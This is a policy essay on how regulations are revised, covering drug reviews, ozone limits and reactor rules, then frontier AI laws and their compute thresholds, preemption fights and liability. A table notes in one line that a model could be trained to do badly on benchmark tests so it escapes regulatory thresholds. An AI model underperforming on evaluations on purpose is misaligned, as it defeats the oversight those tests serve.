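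The GAO reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Times had already been falling before the law, so the law explains at most part of the drop. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

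Deadlines may have led reviewers to rush some approvals. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to cause safety problems later. We can't tell from this finding whether reviewers would have caught those problems with more time, but it is a reason to let regulators extend difficult reviews.

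Critics also say that the fees make the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and the agency negotiates the terms of each renewal of the fee program with industry before Congress votes. At first the law did not let the FDA spend fee money on monitoring drugs after approval, so the fees paid for faster reviews but not for finding mistakes later. But a company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient agency. The FDA therefore has less reason to please individual applicants than credit rating agencies have to please bond issuers.

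Renewal has also given Congress regular chances to fix other problems. The FDA used to learn about side effects mainly from doctors. Few doctors reported them, according to McCray and colleagues, because a busy doctor first had to suspect that the treatment they had chosen was doing harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. At the next renewal, in 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approval.

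A sunset clause changes who has to win in Congress. Suppose that a bill faces five independent hurdles, such as committees and votes in each chamber, and that its opponents have a 20% chance of stopping it at each. It passes with a probability of

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

If an outdated rule has no end date, established firms that profit from it can block a revision about 67% of the time. If the rule expires, those firms must get it renewed, and equally strong opponents have a 67% chance of blocking the renewal.

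Unfortunately, the same is true of useful rules that companies dislike. AI companies have mostly lobbied for weaker rules, so an expiry date could make a safety duty easy for them to defeat. The drug fee law avoids this problem because both the FDA and drug companies want it renewed. If it lapsed, the FDA would have to dismiss reviewers, and companies would wait longer for approvals.

### The first device of a new type

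The FDA also approves high-risk medical devices, such as coronary stents. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first device of a new type spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than the devices that followed it. That implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for the later ones. According to Fierce Biotech's *Study*, Stern estimated that the delay cost $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring such a device to market.

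The wait was largely unrelated to how technically novel a device was, which suggests that caution about unfamiliar technology was not the main cause. Uncertainty about procedure mattered more. In *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, the earlier version of Stern's study, which covers approvals from 1977 to 2007, waits for later devices fell by about 40% once the FDA had set out what an application should contain. A regulator can therefore remove some of the delay by publishing its criteria early, without approving anything more dangerous.

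The first company with a new type of device faces the delay, whether it is an established company or a start-up. But private companies with revenues under $500 million accounted for 7% of the first devices of their type, compared with 14% of follow-on devices. This may be because small firms are worse at inventing new types of device, but they are also less able to pay for a longer wait.

Another study supports the second explanation. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA eased the rules for some types of device and not others. Innovation increased in the types with eased rules, particularly among small and inexperienced firms, and Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries and deaths from defective devices. The FDA probably chose types it already considered fairly safe, so the result may not hold for the riskiest ones.

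### Ozone limits that tighten without ratification

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. By 1992 the member countries had agreed to end nearly all of that use by 1996.

They could move this fast because the treaty lets them tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through an adjustment, which binds every member automatically. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and cost of substitutes. The members then decide whether to adjust the limits, as they did in 1997, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Ninth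 Meeting of the Parties*.

Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust the scope, amount and timing of its limits on chemicals, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. They must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. Under the current rules from UNEP, the United Nations Environment Programme, they try to reach consensus first. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An earlier version instead required the two-thirds to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Members have always reached consensus, though the possibility of a vote probably makes it harder for a few countries to hold out.

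Adjustments take effect sooner than amendments, and the time saved is modest for any single change but adds up. Members adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records that most of them took effect eight months later, on 5 August 1996. In September 1997 the members adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments needed only six months from the official notice to take effect, while the amendment needed twenty ratifications, according to the United Nations, and did not take effect until November 1999. It did not bind countries that had not ratified it.

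Established producers did not block these changes, and some gained from them. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, opposed limits in the early 1980s but accepted international ones in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and earned thin profits, and substitutes could sell for more if governments restricted CFCs, which were cheaper. Accepting limits resembles the strategy of raising rivals' costs, since DuPont's research gave it an advantage over them.

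However, commercial interest doesn't explain everything. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman rejected a request from three senators that the company stop making CFCs. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop. Substitutes were available only on a small scale at the time, so the new evidence seems to have changed the decision.

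The ozone treaty's procedure worked quickly mainly when companies had a substitute to sell. American farmers had no good substitute for methyl bromide, which they used to kill pests in soil, and strawberry growers in California depended on it. The treaty's phase-out date for industrial countries was 2005, but the United States obtained exemptions for some crops until 2016. Producers of HCFCs, which replaced CFCs but still did some damage to the ozone layer, also asked for time to recover their investments. The treaty's members gave industrial countries until 2030 to stop using HCFCs, then in 2007 brought the date forward by about a decade.

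### Reactor rules written for water-cooled plants

Nearly all American nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote its rules for these reactors. A company with a reactor cooled by molten salt or gas had to work out which requirements made sense for its design and ask for exemptions from the rest.

In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) invited comments on a framework for any type of reactor, which it planned to call Part 53, but it shelved the idea a year later. In January 2019 Congress ordered it to try again, with a deadline at the end of 2027. NRC staff sent the commissioners a draft in March 2023. Developers complained that it was longer and more burdensome than the old rules. The commissioners ordered changes a year later, and the NRC published its formal proposal in October 2024.

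The commissioners approved the final rule on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. It reflects decades of work on policy and technology, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies can still use the older routes, and the new one is also open to light-water designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

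Caution explains part of the delay. A reactor accident can ruin a region and a regulator's reputation, but few people notice when a safe reactor isn't built. Some of the caution was reasonable, because the United States has little recent experience of operating reactors that aren't cooled by water. Applicants also caused some delays. In January 2022, the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo because it lacked basic safety information.

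Procedure probably explains more. The NRC used the old rules in December 2023 to approve construction of a small test reactor cooled by molten salt, so those rules did not make new designs impossible. But each company had to negotiate its own exemptions, and the NRC charges applicants roughly $300 for each hour of staff time. The first developer of an unfamiliar type therefore paid for NRC staff to learn about it. Makers of new medical devices bear a similar burden in the form of a longer wait. In 2024 Congress reduced the hourly rate for advanced reactors.

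There is little sign that incumbents blocked the new framework. The industry's main trade association, whose members own existing plants, wanted a more flexible version. Plant owners had nothing to lose, since the rules for their existing plants stayed in place and they might buy the new designs. For decades they ordered very few reactors of any type, so the NRC felt little pressure to modernise its rules.

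Nuclear plant operators do have protection against stricter rules. Since the 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would bring a substantial safety benefit that justifies its cost, unless it considers the requirement necessary for adequate protection. It can still act quickly after an accident. A year after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, it ordered American plants to prepare backup equipment. But in 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to drop a proposed requirement that plants protect that equipment against the floods and earthquakes projected in updated estimates. The majority thought the benefit did not justify a binding rule, and the industry had argued for the same outcome.

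The NRC is now revising most of its other rules. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) traces this "wholesale revision" to an executive order by President Trump. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) describes the agency's proposal to let applicants rely on designs that the Departments of Energy and War have already authorised and tested. A determined president can evidently speed up revision, but faster revision doesn't necessarily produce better rules. Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners in June 2025, which could make the others more reluctant to object to a change they consider unsafe.

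### Is American rulemaking ossified?

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), McGarity argued that additional analyses and outside reviews had made the usual process of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments so rigid that agencies were looking for ways around it. Much of the argument concerns courts, which can reject a rule under "hard look" review if the agency did not justify it thoroughly at the time. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025) still attributes most of the burden courts impose to this kind of review.

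If the argument is right, revisions to existing rules suffer most. McGarity (2013) told the Senate in *Justice Denied* that an agency that has finished a difficult rule has "every incentive to leave well enough alone". It also has less reason to experiment, because it may not be able to undo a mistake easily.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested the theory on the Department of the Interior, which regulates subjects from endangered species to mining. They identified 2,792 proposed rules and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years before and after the courts and presidents had supposedly slowed rulemaking.

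| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules finished within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year of the proposal | 90% | 65% |

The department also produced over 50% more rules a year in the later period. Rulemaking had become slower, but agencies still finished about 90% of their rules within two years. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious ossification was mixed and fairly weak. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006. It reached a similar conclusion and even suggested that procedural requirements could speed rules up.

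Richard Pierce, a law professor, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that they had measured the wrong thing, because the theory concerns the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, not the thousands of routine ones. They had also timed rules only from the formal proposal, although agencies do much of the work before that. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules, which took an average of four years to reach a proposal and another year and a half to finish.

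The new reactor rule illustrates Pierce's second point. The formal proposal came about 69 months after Congress ordered the rule, and the final vote came 17 months after that. Yackee and Yackee's measure would include only the last 17 months.

However, Pierce went too far in applying the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and concluding that most of the department's rules really took six to eight years, because a change to a hunting season needs much less preparation than a limit on toxic air pollution. McGarity has since accepted that the process works reasonably well for minor rules, and even for many major ones, but maintains that it fails when companies are willing to spend heavily to fight a rule.

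High-stakes rules can be slow. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that American workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average between 1981 and 2010, and one took 19 years. But important rules may be slow because they are difficult and contested, not because of the procedures. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) mentions an earlier study of 150 EPA rules that found hardly any link between delay and review by the White House budget office. Settling the question would require comparing a large number of high-stakes rules that faced different procedures, and nobody seems to have done that.

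Revisions are also more common than the theory suggests. The best evidence is *Dynamic Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2016), which McGarity co-authored. It followed 183 rules at three agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, for a total of 462 revisions. Many were trivial, such as changing "of" to "or" in a table. Others mattered more than they looked. For example, one "correction" changed "should" to "shall", which turned advice on concrete construction into a legal duty.

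Only a third of the revisions went through formal notice and comment. For its rules on chemical testing, the EPA often negotiated changes with manufacturers by letter, and the public usually found out only after they were settled. Negotiating this way can keep rules from becoming too hard to change, but it also gives established companies a private influence over the revised rule that a start-up not yet in the market would lack.

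Updates to a federal AI safety rule would probably be more like the slow, contested cases, because the rule would affect some of the richest companies in the world. Routine corrections to reporting forms might still be quick.

### What the adaptable rules have in common

Presidents since Jimmy Carter have repeatedly told agencies to review their old rules, with little effect. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American programmes that were supposed to do this. Only five, including those for air pollution, aircraft and drugs, both gathered new evidence and used it to reconsider the rules. No agency had pushed enthusiastically for such a system, and Congress imposed several. Companies often value stability even when a rule is poor, and campaigners may fear losing earlier gains if a rule is reopened.

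| Field | What prompts a revision | Who decides | How long it has taken | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Crashes and reports of near misses | The FAA, sometimes Congress | Nine days for the first MAX directive, 12 years for fuel tanks | The FAA, Congress or a court |
| Drug reviews | Expiry of the fee law, or a scandal | Congress, on terms the FDA negotiates with industry | Five years between renewals | Congress, though a lapse would hurt everyone |
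| Ozone | Expert assessments at least every four years | Member countries | About eight months from vote to effect in 1995–96 | More than a third of votes, or half of either group of countries |
| Reactors | Accidents, or an order from Congress | The NRC's commissioners | One year after Fukushima, seven years for the new framework | A majority of commissioners, or a court |

In all five successful programmes, the people who gathered evidence were separate from those who decided whether to change the rule. The accident board has no past certification to defend, and the ozone panels do not vote on the limits. This separation makes it harder for a regulator to ignore embarrassing facts, though the second 737 MAX crash shows that a regulator can still do so.

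A deadline for revising rules works best when missing it has consequences. The EPA must review its main air pollution standards every five years, but it has often been late and has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit. It eventually shifted its limits on dust and soot towards the finest particles, after research showed that they did the most harm. Congress renews the drug fee law on schedule because a lapse would cut off money that both the FDA and drug companies need.

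Rules are also easier to update when the change doesn't threaten investments made under the old rule. DuPont could sell substitutes, and owners of existing reactors kept their own licensing rules. Boeing obtained exemptions when it would otherwise have had to redesign its cockpits, as did farmers who had no good replacement for methyl bromide. An optional new route like the NRC's avoids that conflict, but it can't remove a requirement that has become dangerous.

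Four fields that differ in many ways are too few to show which of these features matters most. Causation may also run the other way, with governments building better systems for revising rules where failures are obvious and frightening, as in aviation. Investigators can usually recover a crashed plane's flight recorders, and scientists can measure the ozone layer. Evidence about the AI disasters that safety rules are meant to prevent will be harder to collect, because nobody wants to wait for several to happen.

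## How AI laws can be revised, and how often they have been

The Federal Aviation Administration can restrict an aircraft within days because Congress gave it that power. Few AI regulators have a similar power. California, New York and Illinois wrote their coverage thresholds into statutes, so only their legislatures can change them. In the EU, the European Commission can change the computing threshold, though the European Parliament or the national governments can block the change.

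### Who may change a threshold or a duty

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Under the text in AGORA, the department must consider advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The legislature receives the recommendations but doesn't have to vote on them. The review doesn't cover developers' duties, such as the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents.

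The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that tell a company before it starts training whether the law will cover it. These aims are sensible, but they favour definitions based on computing power over ones based on tests of what a model can do, because a developer plans its computing budget in advance but can't know a model's test scores until the model exists. The department must also align its definitions with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes, so a mistake in federal law could be copied into California's.

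New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services will report every year from 2028 and recommend any needed updates. It can make rules that add paperwork without a vote of the legislature, but it can't bring a new group of companies under the law. California lacks such broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The large developers pay the New York office's costs in proportionate shares, according to the New York State Senate. Unlike the funders of an industry-run authority, they can't withdraw the money if they dislike a decision.

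Illinois will start its reviews last. The Senate's text of SB 315 requires the state's emergency management agency to consult the attorney general and suggest any updates by 1 January 2029, and then every year. A separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, would have required the state's technology department to review definitions and standards, but it stalled in May 2026.

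*Article 51* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Under *Article 97*, it must first consult experts chosen by the member states. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's amending power, which otherwise renews automatically every five years.

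Changing the main duties on developers requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires a yearly check on the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and a wider evaluation by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | Regular advice or review | Who can stop a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The legislature | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | Either chamber, or the governor |
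| RAISE | The legislature | Financial services office, yearly from 2028 | Either chamber, or the governor |
| SB 315 | The legislature | Emergency management agency, yearly from 2029 | Either chamber, or the governor |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | "When necessary" | Parliament or the Council, within three to six months |

A recommendation in California fails if no legislator takes it up, but a delegated act in the EU takes effect unless a majority of all members of Parliament, or a qualified majority in the Council, votes against it. If opponents had a 20% chance of blocking it in each body, the act would survive with a probability of 0.8² = 0.64. A bill that faced five hurdles, each with a 20% chance of stopping it, would pass with a probability of about 0.33.

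But the Commission has to choose to act. The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations, although the leading models now use roughly a hundred times as much computing power. The Commission may see less need to change the threshold because crossing it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below it, flexibility that the American states lack.

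### Why the measures go out of date

Legislators chose training compute because it was a fair guide to a model's abilities. Distillation weakens that connection because it lets a developer copy much of a large model's ability into a small one with a fraction of the compute. SB 53 counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications, but it doesn't mention the compute behind another model's outputs. A developer could therefore distil a model that took 10^27 operations to train into one that took 5 × 10^25, and the smaller model would fall below the law's threshold.

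The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The final text follows California's definitions and has no such clause, so New York's law has the same gap as California's.

Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem at each attempt, and that the user can recognise a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

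1 − 0.99^k

which is about 95% for 300 attempts. A user with enough chips can thus get far more from the same model, but its training compute, and so its legal status, stays the same.

Training also becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would fall tenfold in 8 × log₂10 ≈ 27 months, so a model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2026 would need 10^25 by about April 2028. Eight months is the halving time that Goldstein and Salib cite for cost, so it may be too short for compute alone, because chips get cheaper too.

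How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Covering only the newest models is enough for early warning of new dangers, but not for stopping a known danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, which remains when the model becomes cheaper to build. In SB 53's findings, legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

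Fixed tests go out of date because no score can exceed 100%. Once most models score near the top, the test no longer separates them, as happened with the language benchmark GLUE within about a year. If a score of 75 triggered review, the regulator would soon have to review nearly every cheap model as well. That might be right if 75 marked a real danger, but not if it was only meant to identify the leading models.

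Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure dangers such as loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors largely without people.

Revenue is easier to measure, but it is a weak indicator of danger. The state laws also use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not face the heavier duties until January 2028.

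| Measure | How easily could legislators reset it? | How could a developer get around it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Easily, since it is one number and a formula could raise it | Distil a larger model, or rely on more computation during use |
| Revenue | Easily, and it could rise with inflation | Delay sales. Moving revenue to an affiliate doesn't work |
| Benchmark score | With difficulty, since someone must write and check new tests | Train the model to do badly on the test |

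Revenue seems the hardest of the three to manipulate, because accountants and tax authorities already check it. Benchmarks come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but they require a permanent body with access to the models. A legislature that meets for a few months a year can't maintain a set of secret tests, so whether the law needs a regulator depends partly on which measure it uses.

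### What legislators have changed so far

The European Union made the largest revision with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the AI Omnibus. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and the National Law Review describes it as the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. It delays the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

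The EU separated these changes from a larger package so that they would take effect before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They took effect six days before that deadline and a little over eight months after the Commission proposed them, whereas the original Act took 39 months. European legislators can evidently revise an AI law quickly when they face a deadline.

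The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That was true, since the first harmonised standard gained legal effect only in October 2026. But in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk duties.

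The duties on general-purpose models, for which the Code of Practice was ready, went ahead on time, even though companies had asked to delay them too. If pressure alone explained the delay to the other duties, the companies should have won both delays, so the missing standards probably mattered a good deal. But company pressure was also partly why the standards were missing. Large companies had pushed for an unsuitable international standard, and that dispute held up the European one by more than a year.

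Other parts of the Omnibus are easier to classify. Its ban on AI systems for producing sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented is a useful adaptation, because the problem grew after the EU adopted the Act. The Omnibus also extends some concessions for small firms to mid-sized ones, which should help competitors of the largest companies. It exempts machinery makers from the Act's full high-risk rules, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

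The Omnibus may give established companies an advantage by postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which gives companies up to 16 more months to qualify for the Act's existing grace period. If a company has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A newcomer that launches a hiring tool in 2028 will have to comply from the start. The advantage should fade for software that changes often. The grace period also gives companies some reason not to improve old products.

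No American state appears to have changed a threshold or definition in a frontier AI law that was already in force. New York rewrote RAISE before it took effect, and moved its start from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. The original bill had the attorney general overseeing developers' safety plans, but the rewrite gave that job to the financial services office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rewrite also matches California's definitions, which spares companies some duplicate work, and a specialised office could be good at updating rules. But it removed the ban on dangerous releases too, so it looks like both an adaptation and a concession.

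California may add to the duties in SB 53 less than two years after it became law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report that Governor Newsom commissioned and the state published on 18 November 2026. The report recommends independent monitors in AI laboratories, emergency shutdown orders, and authority for the state to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. If large developers defeat them, that will be evidence of incumbent lock-in only if the developers were protecting an advantage under the existing law.

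### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could do more than any other single decision to lock in the present rules. Its effect depends on whether Congress sets a minimum or a maximum standard. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, New York could keep its stricter 72-hour limit only if the federal standard were a minimum. If it were a maximum, New York's limit would be void, and only Congress could shorten the 15 days.

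Suppose that, in any one year, Congress has a 10% chance of tightening a weak rule, and California, New York and Illinois have a 30% chance each. If the four act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.69

under a federal minimum, and 0.10 under a maximum. A stricter rule in one large state would affect most frontier developers, because they sell everywhere. These numbers are invented, and real legislatures copy one another, but the difference would remain large under most assumptions.

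If a duty has become useless, all three states would have to repeal it before companies could stop complying. If each state has a 30% chance of repealing it in a given year, the chance that all three do so that year is 0.3³, or about 3%. Congress could override all three at once. Having many legislatures makes it easier to add duties and harder to remove them, so people who mainly fear weak rules and people who mainly fear outdated ones may reasonably disagree about preemption.

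So far, attempts to override the states have mostly failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the agencies need a court or Congress to agree. Governor Hochul signed RAISE eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer. The White House has since published a policy framework asking Congress to preempt state laws, including those on "AI development". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

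In June 2026, OpenAI made a more detailed proposal, which it calls "reverse federalism". The states would develop common rules, then Congress would adopt those rules nationally and preempt state laws on the same frontier safety risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could release a model if the center missed its deadline. OpenAI says the framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law".

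Khan replies that the blueprint claims this protection but does not provide it, because audits and evaluations would still burden any start-up that reached the frontier. Khan worries most that Congress could abolish state rules immediately, while the federal tests, definitions and auditors might take years to put in place. A similar delay followed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

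Under reverse federalism, states would experiment first, and federal law would then stop them from experimenting further. If Congress had enacted OpenAI's blueprint in June 2026, California might have been unable to act on its November report, because limits on recursive self-improvement would probably count as rules about the same risks the blueprint covers. OpenAI does want federal institutions that update their standards over time. But an agency that can easily rewrite its rules is also easier for the best-informed companies to influence, as Khan points out. Public notice and comment would give other people a say, but it would also cause some of the delay that McGarity and Pierce complain about.

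The three main bills before Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set a federal minimum for AI legislation and add a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, as Hashim and colleagues report.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model.
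- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which could gather evidence continuously, as a legislature can't. None of the bills is law, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The greatest danger of lock-in may come from bargaining over the bills. Companies that want a single national rule could accept a stricter federal bill in return for a clause barring states from setting stricter rules of their own, and that clause, which made the deal possible, would then be the hardest part to undo.

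### The case for one national rule

A company with customers in 50 states may have to follow 50 laws. If each law cost $100,000 to understand and comply with, the total would be $5 million, or 5% of revenue for a firm that earns $100 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Small firms would then gain most from a single rule, even a fairly strict one. In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them higher compliance costs.

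This argument is stronger for other kinds of AI law than for the frontier laws. Legislators in Utah and Washington, for example, want companion chatbots to remind users at set intervals that they are talking to software, and a small company could easily face several versions of that requirement. The frontier laws cover few companies and are so similar that Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. Their remaining differences mostly affect large developers, which must renew a disclosure statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

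State laws can also reduce duplication without federal preemption. California and New York let their agencies accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. Both states must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets this test. The text from the Illinois General Assembly lets a company satisfy the whole state law by meeting an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires comparable outside audits. A developer could then send one report to several governments, and a state would still have its own law to apply if the federal one weakened.

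Frazier's remedy is sunset clauses and better data collection, so that legislators have to check whether a law works. The data would be useful in any case, but an expiry date could make it easier for wealthy companies to defeat a duty they dislike.

### Would broader laws age better?

Legislators could avoid some of these problems by writing fewer laws specifically about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general law on negligence, fraud, contract and similar matters can already deal with most new technology. When legislators write a statute about a particular technology, they have to guess how it will develop, and large companies help write the statute. If the guess proves wrong, slow procedures make the statute hard to correct. Under general law, judges can apply an old principle to each new case.

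A duty of reasonable care can become stricter without a legislature amending it. In 1928 two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tugs at the time didn't carry radios, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

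Somebody has to work out what a vague duty means, and companies with many lawyers are better placed to do it. The legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why in 1974. A company that is often in court can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to set a helpful precedent, while an opponent with a single case just wants to win it. A start-up also gets less guidance from a phrase like "reasonable care" than from a number. And courts usually act after the harm, which is a poor way to learn about disasters that might kill thousands of people. If such disasters were rare, there would also be few cases to learn from.

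The state laws combine the two approaches. They set exact thresholds but let large developers write their own safety frameworks, which the companies must review at least once a year. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish its reasons within 30 days. The frameworks can keep up with new models even if the thresholds don't. But developers must also take account of the industry's consensus on best practice, which the leading companies will largely form. A newcomer with a better safety method might have to persuade an auditor or a judge that the consensus was wrong, as the barge owners' lawyers did in the tugboat case.
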